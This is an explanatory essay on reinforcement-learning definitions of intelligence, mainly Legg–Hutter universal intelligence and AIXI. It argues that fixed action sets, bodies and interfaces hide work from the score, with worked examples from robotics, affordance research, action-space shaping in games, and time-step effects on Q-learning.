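# How reinforcement learning definitions of general intelligence treat actions, bodies and environments

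## The reinforcement learning definition of intelligence and what it takes as given

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn from reward. A program acts, receives a numerical reward based on how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Researchers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Some also use its vocabulary to define intelligence as the ability to earn a lot of reward in many different environments.

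The best-known definition of this kind is Legg–Hutter intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define it as an agent's expected total reward, added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the definition in *From AGI to ASI* to give some formal grounding to the difference between human-level AI and superintelligence, though they add that they don't use the score literally. Legg and Hutter both worked on that Google DeepMind report.

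### The loop between agent and environment

If someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup, describing the task in reinforcement learning terms requires dividing it into an agent and an environment. The agent is the system that receives observations and chooses actions, which here is the program that steers the robot. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the kitchen, the cup, the person waiting for it, and the robot's own wheels, arm and camera. At each step, the environment sends an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, which is one symbol from a finite list such as *forward*, *turn left* or *close gripper*. The wheels turn or the gripper closes, and the environment sends the next observation and reward. The reward might be 1 when the person gets the cup and 0 at every other step.

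A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what has happened so far. If the robot has received observation o₁ and reward r₁, sent action a₁, and then received o₂ and r₂, its policy gives a probability for each action it could send next. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule that gives a probability for each observation and reward that could come next, given the history up to the latest action. A policy may draw on the whole history, and the framework places no conditions on how the agent arrives at its choice. Some critics object that an enormous look-up table of ready answers could do well on any test of outward behaviour. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care, so long as the agent really can solve a huge range of problems.

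Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tape. The machines share two tapes. The agent's machine writes an action, the environment's machine reads it and writes back an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other can neither read nor alter, so only symbols on the shared tapes pass between agent and environment. The arrangement is symmetrical except that only the environment gives rewards. Hutter's reason for this is practical. People will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to be the ones who decide what is good and bad.

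An agent needs some way to learn what counts as success, and Legg and Hutter use reward, as animal trainers do. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would require a command of language that even a clever dog lacks. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what earns the reward can be anything from winning a game to delivering a cup. Legg and Hutter noticed a drawback in animal experiments that their own measure shares. A poor result may mean that the subject could not solve the task, or only that it never worked out what the task was.

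### The formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to a person, a fly and a chatbot alike, without favouring any particular senses, goals or hardware. They began with definitions of human intelligence that psychologists had given, and found the same few elements again and again: an individual dealing with something outside itself, some objective at which it can succeed, and surroundings that it does not fully know in advance. They condensed these into a phrase. Intelligence, they wrote, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula turns that phrase into arithmetic:

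Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum Σ runs over every environment μ in the set E.

Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the score of a policy, π. The formula represents an agent only by its behavior, so Legg and Hutter also use π for the agent.

V(π, μ) is the value of the policy in one environment, meaning the total reward that an agent following π can expect to collect in μ. Over an unlimited future this total may be infinite, and which agent is ahead can depend on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 at every step, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, but somebody has to choose the factor, and with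 a factor of 0.95 an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment's rewards then determine whether speed matters. A kitchen that gives 1 for delivering the cup, however late it arrives, does not reward speed, while one that gives 2^(−k) for delivery at step k halves the reward with every step of delay.

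E is the set of all computable environments that satisfy this limit. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of its outcomes. The outcomes can still be random, as in a game of coin tosses. Without the restriction to computable environments, most environments would be infinitely complex and have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter argue that the restriction has no practical drawback, because all known laws of physics are consistent with it.

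K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random digits has high complexity, because hardly any program for it is shorter than the string. (Program lengths depend somewhat on the computer that runs them, and so does the score.)

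The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. It represents Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit, on average, from reasoning this way, so they let simple environments dominate the sum. They distinguish complexity from difficulty. An environment can have intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but very easy.

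A toy version with two environments shows how the weights work. One environment has a complexity of 3 bits and the other 5 bits. Agents A and B earn the values below.

| Environment | Weight | Value for A | Weighted value for A | Value for B | Weighted value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 = 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.003125 | 1.0 | 0.03125 |
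| Total | | | about 0.116 | | about 0.081 |

Agent A scores as more intelligent, although B earns more total reward, 1.4 against 1.0. B's maximum value in the 5-bit environment adds less to its intelligence score than a value of 0.3 in the 3-bit environment would.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no algorithm can compute K for every input, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly for an actual system. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition and leave a practical test to later work. They use examples to argue that the definition ranks agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get high reward in one complex environment and very little elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and acts at random one time in ten, would learn some regularity in almost every environment, so it should rank above Deep Blue.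 A learner that remembers two steps back should rank higher still, because it can handle an environment that gives reward only when the agent alternates between *up* and *down*. These rankings are plausible, but they depend on judgements about which terms in the sum are large.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The ideal agent AIXI scores highest under the formula and was defined before it. Hutter starts with an agent that already knows the law μ of its environment. Its best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, and finding that policy requires only computation. An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know μ, so Hutter replaces μ with ξ, a mixture of all computable environments in which each has the weight 2^(−K(μ)). AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward in this mixture.

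An agent that maximises expected reward in the mixture ξ must also have the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence, because expected reward in a mixture is the weighted sum of the expected rewards in its parts. Legg and Hutter (2006) point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that a policy's intelligence, Υ(π), is therefore the same quantity as its expected reward in the mixture, V(π, ξ). AIXI ranks highest because of how Legg and Hutter defined the scale, so its rank is not independent evidence that the scale measures intelligence.

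The two toy environments can show how AIXI would choose an action. Their weights, 1/8 and 1/32, give odds of 4 to 1 that the agent is in the 3-bit environment. Suppose the agent's first observation has a probability of 0.1 in that environment and 0.8 in the 5-bit one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by these probabilities, which gives 0.4 to 0.8, so the 5-bit environment is now twice as likely as the other. The agent then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the new odds. AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity, because an action that gives no reward now already has a high expected total if it would reveal which environment the agent is in and that knowledge would lead to more reward later. Genewein and colleagues say more generally that AIXI explores where it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is sure enough.

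No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable, and the planning would require far too much computation even if it were. Hutter constructed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computing time is of the order t × 2^l, so it doubles with each extra bit of allowed length. His later survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

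AIXI's optimality is also narrower than the name "universal" suggests. It has the best weighted average performance across environments, but other agents can beat it in particular ones. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of AIXI-family agents, includes a theorem that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, meaning that even with unlimited time, its performance need not approach the best possible in every computable environment. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it cannot appear inside any of the environments it considers. Work on embedded agents, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), tries to address this limitation.

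### What someone must settle before scoring starts

One policy has to run in every environment in the sum. That is possible only if all the environments accept the same action symbols and send the same kinds of observation. Before anyone can give an agent a score, then, four things must already be in place:

- The action symbols. They form a finite set, and Legg and Hutter's own example is *left*, *right*, *up* and *down*. The robot's program can send *close gripper* if that is on the list, but it cannot add an entry to the list.
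- The observation symbols. These too form a finite set. Legg and Hutter chose finite sets deliberately, on the ground that no agent should take in or send out unlimited information in a single step, though the sets may be extremely large.
- The law of the environment. This gives every action its effects and every observation its causes. For the cup it covers the friction of the floor and the weight of the china, and equally the reach of the arm, the strength of the grip and the blind spots of the camera. The robot's body is part of this law.
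- The reward. The environment determines what earns reward, when and how much.

The agent may not know any of this when the loop starts. The robot's program may have no information about what the symbol *close gripper* does, so it has to learn by sending the symbol and observing what happens. But the law it learns this way already existed when the loop started.

Legg and Hutter had some doubts about where the reward belongs. They write that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that nothing in a universe is inherently a reward for a particular agent. In people this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. But they could not let the agent set its own reward, because a perfect agent would always give itself the maximum and the score would be meaningless. They conclude that the most accurate model would have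 a third part, a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment.

Reinforcement learning researchers also commonly count the body as part of the environment. In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to treat a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors as environment, in a passage that the forum post *The definition of self* quotes. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also lets the designer choose the level of the actions, which can range from setting the voltage on a robot arm's motor to deciding to go to graduate school. In another textbook's section *Agents and Environments*, an agent consists of a body and a controller, so what Legg and Hutter call the agent would be roughly the controller alone.

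The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that the definition builds the goal into the environment through the reward, so each "environment" is really a whole task. The environment also includes the body, and the agent only has to send it instructions. Ngo notes that readers from outside the field who miss this might think the definition counts a physically stronger agent as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter see the same arrangement as a strength. They say the definition can cover agents with any sensors and actuators because everything passes through general channels of symbols.

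Critics object that a definition starting from a given set of actions, a given body and a given goal leaves out work that an intelligent system must do for itself, such as finding out what it can do. They add that a task's difficulty depends on the body and surroundings of the system attempting it, and that an account of intelligence therefore cannot treat the body or surroundings as background.

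## What a ready-made set of actions leaves out

The complaint is older than Legg–Hutter intelligence. In the early 1990s, critics of symbolic AI, in which programs reason with hand-written symbols, argued that researchers did the hardest part of each problem themselves and left the rest to the program.

### Abstraction by researchers, search by programs

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this argument in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". One of his examples is a standard planning puzzle in which a hungry person is sitting on a chair and a banana hangs from the ceiling just out of reach. A child who sees a photograph of the room can suggest a plan, such as moving the chair and standing on it. Instead of a photograph, planning programs of the time received symbols such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANAS, along with facts such as that a person can stand on a chair. Someone had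 already looked at the room, ignored the wallpaper and the colour of the chair, and kept the few facts that matter for reaching a banana. Brooks considered this abstraction the essence of intelligence, and he complained that researchers did it themselves, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search" (quoted in a later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*).

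Brooks was mainly writing about descriptions of the world, but his point also applies to actions. A planning program for this puzzle also needs a list of the person's possible actions, such as *push chair* and *climb onto chair*. Once it has the list, it only has to find the right order. Someone who has only ever sat on chairs must first think of climbing onto one, but whoever wrote the list has already done that for the program.

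Brooks's remedy was to build mobile robots that sense and act in ordinary rooms, and he held that most of what they do requires little or no symbolic representation. This dealt with only part of the problem, because the robots still didn't work out for themselves what they could do. He and his colleagues chose the robots' motors and sensors and wrote their layers of behaviour by hand. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for research on complete agents, and proposes software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less. The reply is right that wheels and arms are not essential, since a program that manages files acts on real things and can do real damage. But its commands, such as *copy* and *delete*, are as ready-made as *climb onto chair*, because programmers designed each one to do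 something useful in a single step.

The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter similarly argued in 1992 that researchers usually code a program's data by hand into a "near-optimal form" before the program works on it. Moson's *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences* reproduces the passage. Their example is BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws. Its designers gave it the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to go round it, and BACON found Kepler's third law, which relates the two. Kepler had many kinds of data, which he could have interpreted in many ways, and nobody had told him which two quantities to compare.

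Chalmers, French and Hofstadter drew the stronger conclusion that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle, so nobody can defend a program like BACON by supposing that another module will supply its data ready-made. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) disagreed in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They had built one of the criticized programs, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which takes descriptions of two situations and finds which of their parts correspond. They accepted that building descriptions and using them interact, but argued that the two processes alternate and that researchers can still learn something by studying each separately.

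Their best evidence is PHINEAS, a larger program that uses the engine as one component. In one run it received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water. PHINEAS had no concept of heat flow, so it could not explain the changes. It searched its store of explained examples, found one in which flowing liquid made two pressures equal, and matched pressure to temperature. It then created a new process, labelled PROCESS-1, to do for temperature what liquid flow does for pressure. PHINEAS therefore added a concept that no one had put into its description of the brick. But its designers had still done hand-coding at an earlier stage, by supplying the store of examples and describing the brick in terms of qualities such as temperature.

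I think a fair reading for reinforcement learning is that a fixed list of actions does not make a test worthless.

A score can measure how well a system uses the actions it has without measuring how well it finds those actions.

Robotics long relied on ready-made sets of actions. In *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) wrote that most working robots still used hand-coded abstractions, and that even carefully designed ones failed easily when the world changed. They wanted robots to learn their own abstractions, weighing the computation each one saves against the performance it may lose. They also pointed out that an agent's body is a design choice, since its senses, joints and motor power affect what it can learn and do.

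### The cup at three levels

The household robot can show how much work a list of actions may hide. Suppose it stands between the kitchen counter and the person who wants the cup, so that its arm can do the whole job. An engineer could let the steering program send any of the following:

| What the program can send | Choices per step | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *reach for cup*, *grasp*, *reach for person*, *release* | 4 | 5 | 4^5 = 1,024 |
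| Small hand movements (*left*, *right*, *up*, *down*), *open* and *close* | 6 | 20 | 6^20 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 |
| A torque, or turning force, for each of 7 joints: one way, the other way or none | 3^7 = 2,187 | 500 | 2,187^500 ≈ 10^1670 |

The arm, the cup and the person are the same in every row. At 100 ticks per second, the 500 steps in the last row take five seconds.

With the four commands, a program needs almost no knowledge. If every command works and pointless ones have no effect, 13 of the 1,024 possible sequences get the cup to the person, so a program choosing commands at random would succeed about once in 79 attempts. A program choosing torques at random would only make the arm twitch. The difference comes from the software behind *grasp* and the other commands, which someone had to write or train.

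The last column does not measure difficulty, though, because difficulty also depends on feedback. A lock with 3,500 dials, each with three positions, has exactly as many combinations as the arm has torque sequences. If there is no feedback until every dial is correct, nobody will ever open the lock by trial and error. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the correct position, a burglar can open the lock in at most 7,000 turns.

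An arm gives a lot of feedback of this kind. A short rule can control a joint by pushing it towards the target angle and braking when it is close to that angle and moving fast. Seven copies of the rule, one for each joint, can produce a workable sequence of 500 torques without comparing sequences. Small errors matter little, because the rule corrects them at the next tick and a great many of the 10^1670 sequences would deliver the cup. It is still hard to choose the target angles, allow for how each joint's movement disturbs the others, and grip the cup firmly enough without breaking it.

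Feedback can even increase the number of possible strategies while making the task easier. Suppose that after each choice, the robot tells the four-command program whether the command worked. The program can then repeat a failed *grasp*. It can also respond differently to each possible series of reports, which gives it 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations to plan for. There are 4^31, or about 4.6 × 10^18, ways to assign a command to each situation, compared with about a thousand strategies without feedback.

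### Moving a translator across the boundary

The software that turns commands into torques can count as part of the environment or as part of the agent. Let μ be the bare environment, which accepts torques, and let g be the translator. It takes a command such as *grasp*, sends the corresponding torques to μ, and passes the resulting observations and rewards back. A policy π that chooses commands can then run in "μ with g", an environment that accepts commands. Alternatively, one can join g to π. The result is a combined policy, written g∘π, that sends torques directly to μ. The two arrangements earn the same expected reward:

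V(π, μ with g) = V(g∘π, μ)

The probability of any course of events is the product of the probability that π sends a certain command, the probability that μ responds to the resulting torques with certain observations and rewards, the probability that π then sends the next command, and so on. Moving the boundary changes none of these factors, so every course of events has the same probability and brings the same rewards in both arrangements. For example, if π sends *grasp* with probability 0.8, and the grasping torques earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the expected reward is 0.72 wherever the boundary falls.

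The identity depends on the combined policy's ability to use its past. Suppose *fetch* and *tidy* start with the same torques, and π always finishes whichever command it has begun. Those torques alone aren't enough to identify the command. The combined policy must either remember its past commands or work out from the whole history how likely each one was and act with the right probabilities. Legg–Hutter policies can do this because they can use the whole history, but a policy that reacts only to the latest observation generally can't.

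The two arrangements also differ in timing. If *grasp* takes 100 ticks, μ gives 100 rewards while π waits, and g has to add them up and report the total. Every command must eventually end, because if *grasp* ran forever, π would never get another turn or receive the total reward.

Discounting later rewards by a constant factor per step needs the same care. Suppose the factor is 0.99 per tick and the cup arrives at tick 500. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. Applying 0.99 once for each of five 100-tick commands would instead make the same reward worth about 0.95. To keep the values equal, each command must have a factor of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and any reward that arrives partway through a command must be discounted according to the tick when it arrives. The Legg–Hutter formula avoids this problem because it uses no separate discount.

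Because of this identity, the reward alone doesn't show how much of the result came from the policy π and how much from the translator g. A simple policy with an excellent translator can earn the same reward as a sophisticated policy that has to produce every torque itself. If an examiner treats g as part of the environment and attributes the whole result to π, the policy gets credit for reaching and grasping when it only put four commands in order.

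At one extreme, the interface lets the agent directly set the world to any state. For example, sending one symbol puts the cup in the person's hand. An agent that knows its goal then needs no plan, skill or perception, only the right symbol. An agent that doesn't know its goal still has to discover which state earns reward, which could take a million tries if there are a million possible states and no hints. At the other extreme, none of the symbols has any effect, and every policy earns the same reward. An agent doesn't benefit in either case from being skilled at bringing about a state indirectly.

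### Environments with crude interfaces

Defenders of the Legg–Hutter definition have the strong reply that its sum runs over all computable environments with bounded reward, so it already includes those in which commands do nothing convenient, such as kitchens where *left* closes the gripper or where a symbol does something only as part of a long code. To score well across all these environments, an agent has to find out what its symbols do.

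An agent can control the arm's torques with only four symbols, *left*, *right*, *up* and *down*. These form 4^6 = 4,096 strings of six, enough to give each of the 2,187 torque combinations its own string. (Strings of five would give only 1,024.) An environment can collect six symbols, look up the matching combination and move the arm for one tick. The five-second task would take 3,000 symbols. The sum can therefore still include torque control when the list of actions is finite.

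How much these environments count depends on their complexity. Let μ now be an environment with a convenient interface, and let g be a translator that makes it awkward. One way to describe the awkward version is to write down a program for μ, a program for g and some fixed instructions for connecting them. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

K(μ with g) ≤ K(μ) + K(g) + c,

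where c is the length of the connecting instructions. It depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs, but not on μ or g. In terms of weights, the awkward version has at least 2^(−K(g) − c) times the weight of the original. Four symbols have only 24 possible orders, so five bits are enough to say how to swap them. Each swapped version therefore has at least 1/32 of the original's weight, apart from the effect of c. An agent that assumes *left* always means left will lose reward in environments that make a real contribution to the sum.

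The inequality only partly supports the reply, because it guarantees that awkward versions have some weight but doesn't show that they decide the ranking. Suppose a convenient environment has a complexity of 3 bits and its awkward version has 5 bits more. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/256. An agent that earns the maximum reward in both gets a score of about 0.129, while one that earns it only in the convenient version gets 0.125, so mastering the awkward interface raises the score by about 3%. But one environment can have many awkward versions, and 32 like this one would together have the same weight as the original.

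Providing a convenient action can also make an environment more complex. If μ is a detailed simulation of the arm and g is a large program that provides *grasp*, the version with *grasp* may take far more bits to describe than the version that accepts torques. The formula would then give more weight to the torque version, which is the harder interface. But a programmer can also write a toy kitchen in which the cup is a mark on a grid and *grasp* moves the mark. That program has no torques and is much shorter than a physics simulation. The programmer has done the kind of abstraction that Brooks complained about. The sum includes both kinds of kitchen, and the inequality alone does not determine how much each contributes to an agent's score.

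### Learning what actions do and deciding what to treat as one

The reply works well for an agent that has to learn what its actions do, but critics also have in mind the work of deciding what to treat as an action. In a stream of 500 torques, nothing marks where a grasp begins or ends. A robot might learn exactly how each torque moves each joint and still have no unit such as *close the fingers until they press on something*. It could equally group the same torques into *lift by ten centimetres* or *knock the cup over*. Which grouping is useful depends on what the robot needs to do next.

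AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, never has to make this decision because it can consider all 10^1670 torque sequences. Any real agent has to make it, because its computation is limited and it must plan in larger units.

Legg and Hutter would probably not see this as a defect. They reject definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources. They argue that such limits need no mention if they are unavoidable, and that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built with it were intelligent. They treat the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" mainly as a question of how quickly an agent can learn. On this view, finding good units is one way of earning reward, and an agent that does it well will score higher wherever it helps.

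That answer is consistent, and it clarifies the disagreement. Someone who wants to compare results can leave the choice of units inside the agent and score only its output. But finding out whether a system can develop its own repertoire requires a test in which nobody has supplied one. It also requires looking at more than total reward, because a high score could come from good units or from a lot of computation applied to poor ones.

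### Affordances and multi-step actions

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on parts of this problem. One approach uses affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that an environment allows a particular creature to take. Water makes swimming possible for a fish but not for a land animal. In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) defined affordances in a form that a learning program can use.

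The definition of an affordance starts with an intent, which specifies the result an action should have in each state as a desired probability distribution over the states that follow. An action fulfils its intent in a state to degree ε if the distance between the desired and actual distributions is at most ε. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The affordance is a set of state-action pairs in which the intent is fulfilled to the chosen degree.

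Suppose the intent of *close gripper* is for the robot to be holding the cup. When the hand is around the cup, the action succeeds nine times in ten. The intended probabilities of holding and not holding the cup are 1 and 0, and the actual ones are 0.9 and 0.1, so the distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. When the hand is at the other end of the counter, the action never succeeds, so the distance is 1. If the limit is 0.2, the robot can treat *close gripper* as available in the first state and ignore it in the second.

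Ignoring some actions reduces the computation needed for planning. Khetarpal and colleagues timed a standard planning method in grid worlds of increasing size, where each movement had a 50% chance of failing. Planning took much less time when affordances limited the actions considered, especially on grids larger than 15 squares across. But ignoring too many actions can make plans worse. In another test, a program had to learn how a 19-by-19 maze worked from random movements. With only 25 to 200 short runs of experience, it planned best when it considered an intermediate number of actions, because a longer list gave it more to learn than the data could support and a shorter one ruled out useful moves. With more data, longer lists became better.

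A program can also learn the affordances themselves. In a further experiment, a point moved around a box with a wall across it, and a small neural network learned from random movements where the point could move in each of four directions. A second network learned to predict where the point would end up, training only on movements that the first network classified as possible. The researchers then tested a leftward movement much larger than any in the training data. All five networks trained this way made reasonable predictions, compared with one of five ordinary networks. For an equally large movement into the wall, the ordinary networks predicted that the point would pass through it. The others made no prediction, because the first network had classified the movement as impossible.

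The theory also gives a limit on how much value a program can lose by planning as though every action had its intended result. If the intended and actual probabilities differ by at most ε in total, the loss is at most 2εγR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the program can lose at most 1.8 out of a possible total of 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198, which is uninformative because the possible total is only 100. The limit is useful only when the program doesn't look far ahead or its intents are very accurate.

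Affordances give the robot no new actions, because they only narrow an existing list. In these experiments, people supplied both that list and the intents. Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the intents by hand is a limitation and suggest that programs could learn them too, much as other programs learn to find useful subgoals.

Multi-step actions, which researchers call options, let a program add to its list of actions. An option has a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs and a rule for when to stop. For example, a robot's *grasp cup* option could start wherever the cup is within reach, control the torques in the arm, and stop when sensors in its fingers detect pressure or two seconds have passed. If the robot learns this option by itself, it creates part of its own translator g.

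New options make planning shorter but add choices at each step. A robot that adds 12 options to its four commands has 16^5 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of five, up from 1,024. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that affordances could limit this growth. If only three of the 16 choices are possible in each state, the robot has 3^5 = 243 sequences to consider.

A program that learns options still needs some standard for which ones to keep. A designer can choose the subgoals or the rule by which the program finds them, and either choice affects which options it learns. Options also don't let the robot do anything its original actions couldn't, since each option is carried out as a series of torques. The best reward that a program with unlimited computation could earn therefore stays the same. A program with limited computation may still earn much more with good options, because it can find aாsequence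 of five options when it would never have found the equivalent sequence of 500 torques.

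## Experiments that change the actions and keep the task

Researchers can measure how much the list of actions matters to a program with limited computation. They keep the goal and the world the same, change what the program can send or receive, and compare the results. Early experiments used programs that learned a game or a simulated robot from scratch. Many recent ones use language models, which already have broad general knowledge and can write their own code.

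### Adding and removing buttons in video games

A video game's rules determine what counts as winning, but a researcher chooses which buttons a learning program can press. The shooting game Doom has 38 buttons and five continuous controls, such as mouse movement. In a Doom competition with two tracks, the winners reduced these to 6 and 256 actions. In a Minecraft competition, some entrants kept the *attack* button held down because this helped their programs learn to gather resources. Designers mostly made such choices by intuition. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) tested whether these choices help.

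They tried removing buttons and replacing continuous controls with a few fixed choices, such as turning left or right at a set speed. They also merged buttons into combinations, so that eight on-off buttons would become a single list of 2^8 = 256 actions. Most of their programs learned by proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that brought more reward than expected.

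| Game | Change to the actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to a point on a plane | More actions to choose from | Slower learning |
| Atari games | All 18 joystick and button actions instead of only those the game needs | Little difference overall, but better scores in *Enduro* |
| Doom | Continuous mouse turning instead of turn buttons | No learning except in the simplest scenario |
| Doom | Extra buttons for moving backward and sideways | Better scores in the harder scenarios |
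| Obstacle Tower, a platform game | An extra button for moving backward | Slower learning |
| StarCraft II, building an economy or an army | Only the commands that the goal requires | Faster learning in one case and a better final score in the other |
| StarCraft II, collecting minerals or fighting | Only the commands that the goal requires | No improvement |

Merging buttons made little difference in most games. The effect of removing them varied, because a button can affect both the best a program can play and how quickly it learns. In Doom, stepping sideways makes better play possible. In Obstacle Tower, *backward* mainly cancels *forward* while the program is still pressing buttons at random. After 100 moves in a corridor, a program that only has *forward* is 100 steps from where it started, while one that chooses randomly between the two is typically within about ten.

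The StarCraft II results show how much the interface can affect a score. The game has hundreds of basic commands, and many of them also need a screen position or a unit to act on. Programs given only the commands they needed to build an economy or an army scored better even at the beginning of training. They were still acting at random then, so that early advantage came entirely from people having shortened the list. Blocking commands that were unavailable at a given moment was also crucial for learning to build an army. This resembles the affordances that Khetarpal and colleagues studied, except that the game provided the list of available commands.

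Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions and add others once the program can learn. Their evidence is limited, since they ran the Doom experiments ten times but the Obstacle Tower ones only three. They also weakened the enemies in one Doom scenario, which was otherwise too hard to learn in the time available. Some of the differences came from the software. In the simplest game, programs that chose a continuous direction learned more slowly than any others with one code library, but with another they learned faster than programs that had to turn and drive like a tank.

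### Why shorter time steps can make learning harder

An experimenter can also keep the same actions and change only how often the program chooses one. A robot that chooses 100 times a second can do everything it could do choosing ten times a second, since it can repeat each action ten times. More frequent choices therefore cannot lower the best possible score. Yet Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, found that choosing more often can make Q-learning, a widely used family of learning methods, fail.

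Q-learning relies on two quantities. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward a program can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward it can expect from state s if it takes action a for one step and follows its policy after that. The program learns to estimate Q and picks the action with the highest estimate.

Let δt be the length of a step in seconds. If r(s, a) is the reward per second and γ is the discount factor per second, then

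Q(s, a) = r(s, a) × δt + γ^δt × V(s′),

where s′ is the state at the end of the step. The derivation then needs only two approximations:

- In a short step the world can change only a little. If F(s, a) is the speed and direction of the change, s′ is approximately s + F(s, a) × δt. As long as V is smooth, V(s′) is approximately V(s) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a) × δt, where ∇V(s) describes how fast the value rises in each direction.
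- The discount for a short step, γ^δt, is approximately 1 + δt × ln γ.

Substituting both into the equation, and leaving out terms that shrink faster than δt, gives

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt × [r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a) + V(s) × ln γ].

The action a appears only inside the brackets, and δt multiplies everything there. As δt approaches zero, the value of every action approaches V(s), so in the limit Q contains no information about which action is best.

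Suppose the household robot is carrying the cup and is 5 metres from the person. It moves at 1 metre per second, the reward for arriving is 1, and the discount factor is 0.8 per second. If it heads straight for the person, the value is 0.8^5, or about 0.328. If it moves away for one step and then turns round, it arrives two steps later.

| Length of step | Value of moving closer | Value of moving away | Difference | Difference divided by δt |
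|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.32768 | 0.20972 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.32768 | 0.31338 | 0.0143 | 0.143 |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.32768 | 0.32622 | 0.00146 | 0.146 |
| 0.001 seconds | 0.32768 | 0.32753 | 0.000146 | 0.146 |

A program with exact values would choose correctly in every row, but real programs estimate values with neural networks, which make errors. If each estimate can be off by 0.005, the program still ranks the two moves correctly with steps of 0.1 seconds. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the combined error can be almost seven times the difference between the two moves' values, so the program may rank them incorrectly.

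Short steps also undermine the common method of exploring by taking a random action some fixed fraction of the time. A robot that acts 1,000 times a second and chooses one action in ten at random makes about 100 random pushes every second, and they mostly cancel out. Tallec and colleagues prove that in the limit of ever shorter steps, the robot follows a single predictable path, so it stops exploring.

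Their remedy, which builds on a method that Baird proposed in 1994, is to learn the last column of the table instead of the differences themselves. The program uses one network for V and another for the advantage A, which doesn't vanish as steps get shorter, and combines them as Q = V + δt × A. It subtracts the advantage of the action its policy prefers, so that this action always has an advantage of zero and value can't shift between the two networks. It explores with random noise that lasts for a certain time in seconds, so the pushes don't cancel. It also makes each learning update proportional to δt. If the updates shrink more slowly than that, the networks' parameters can grow without limit in a very short time, and if they shrink faster, the parameters hardly move.

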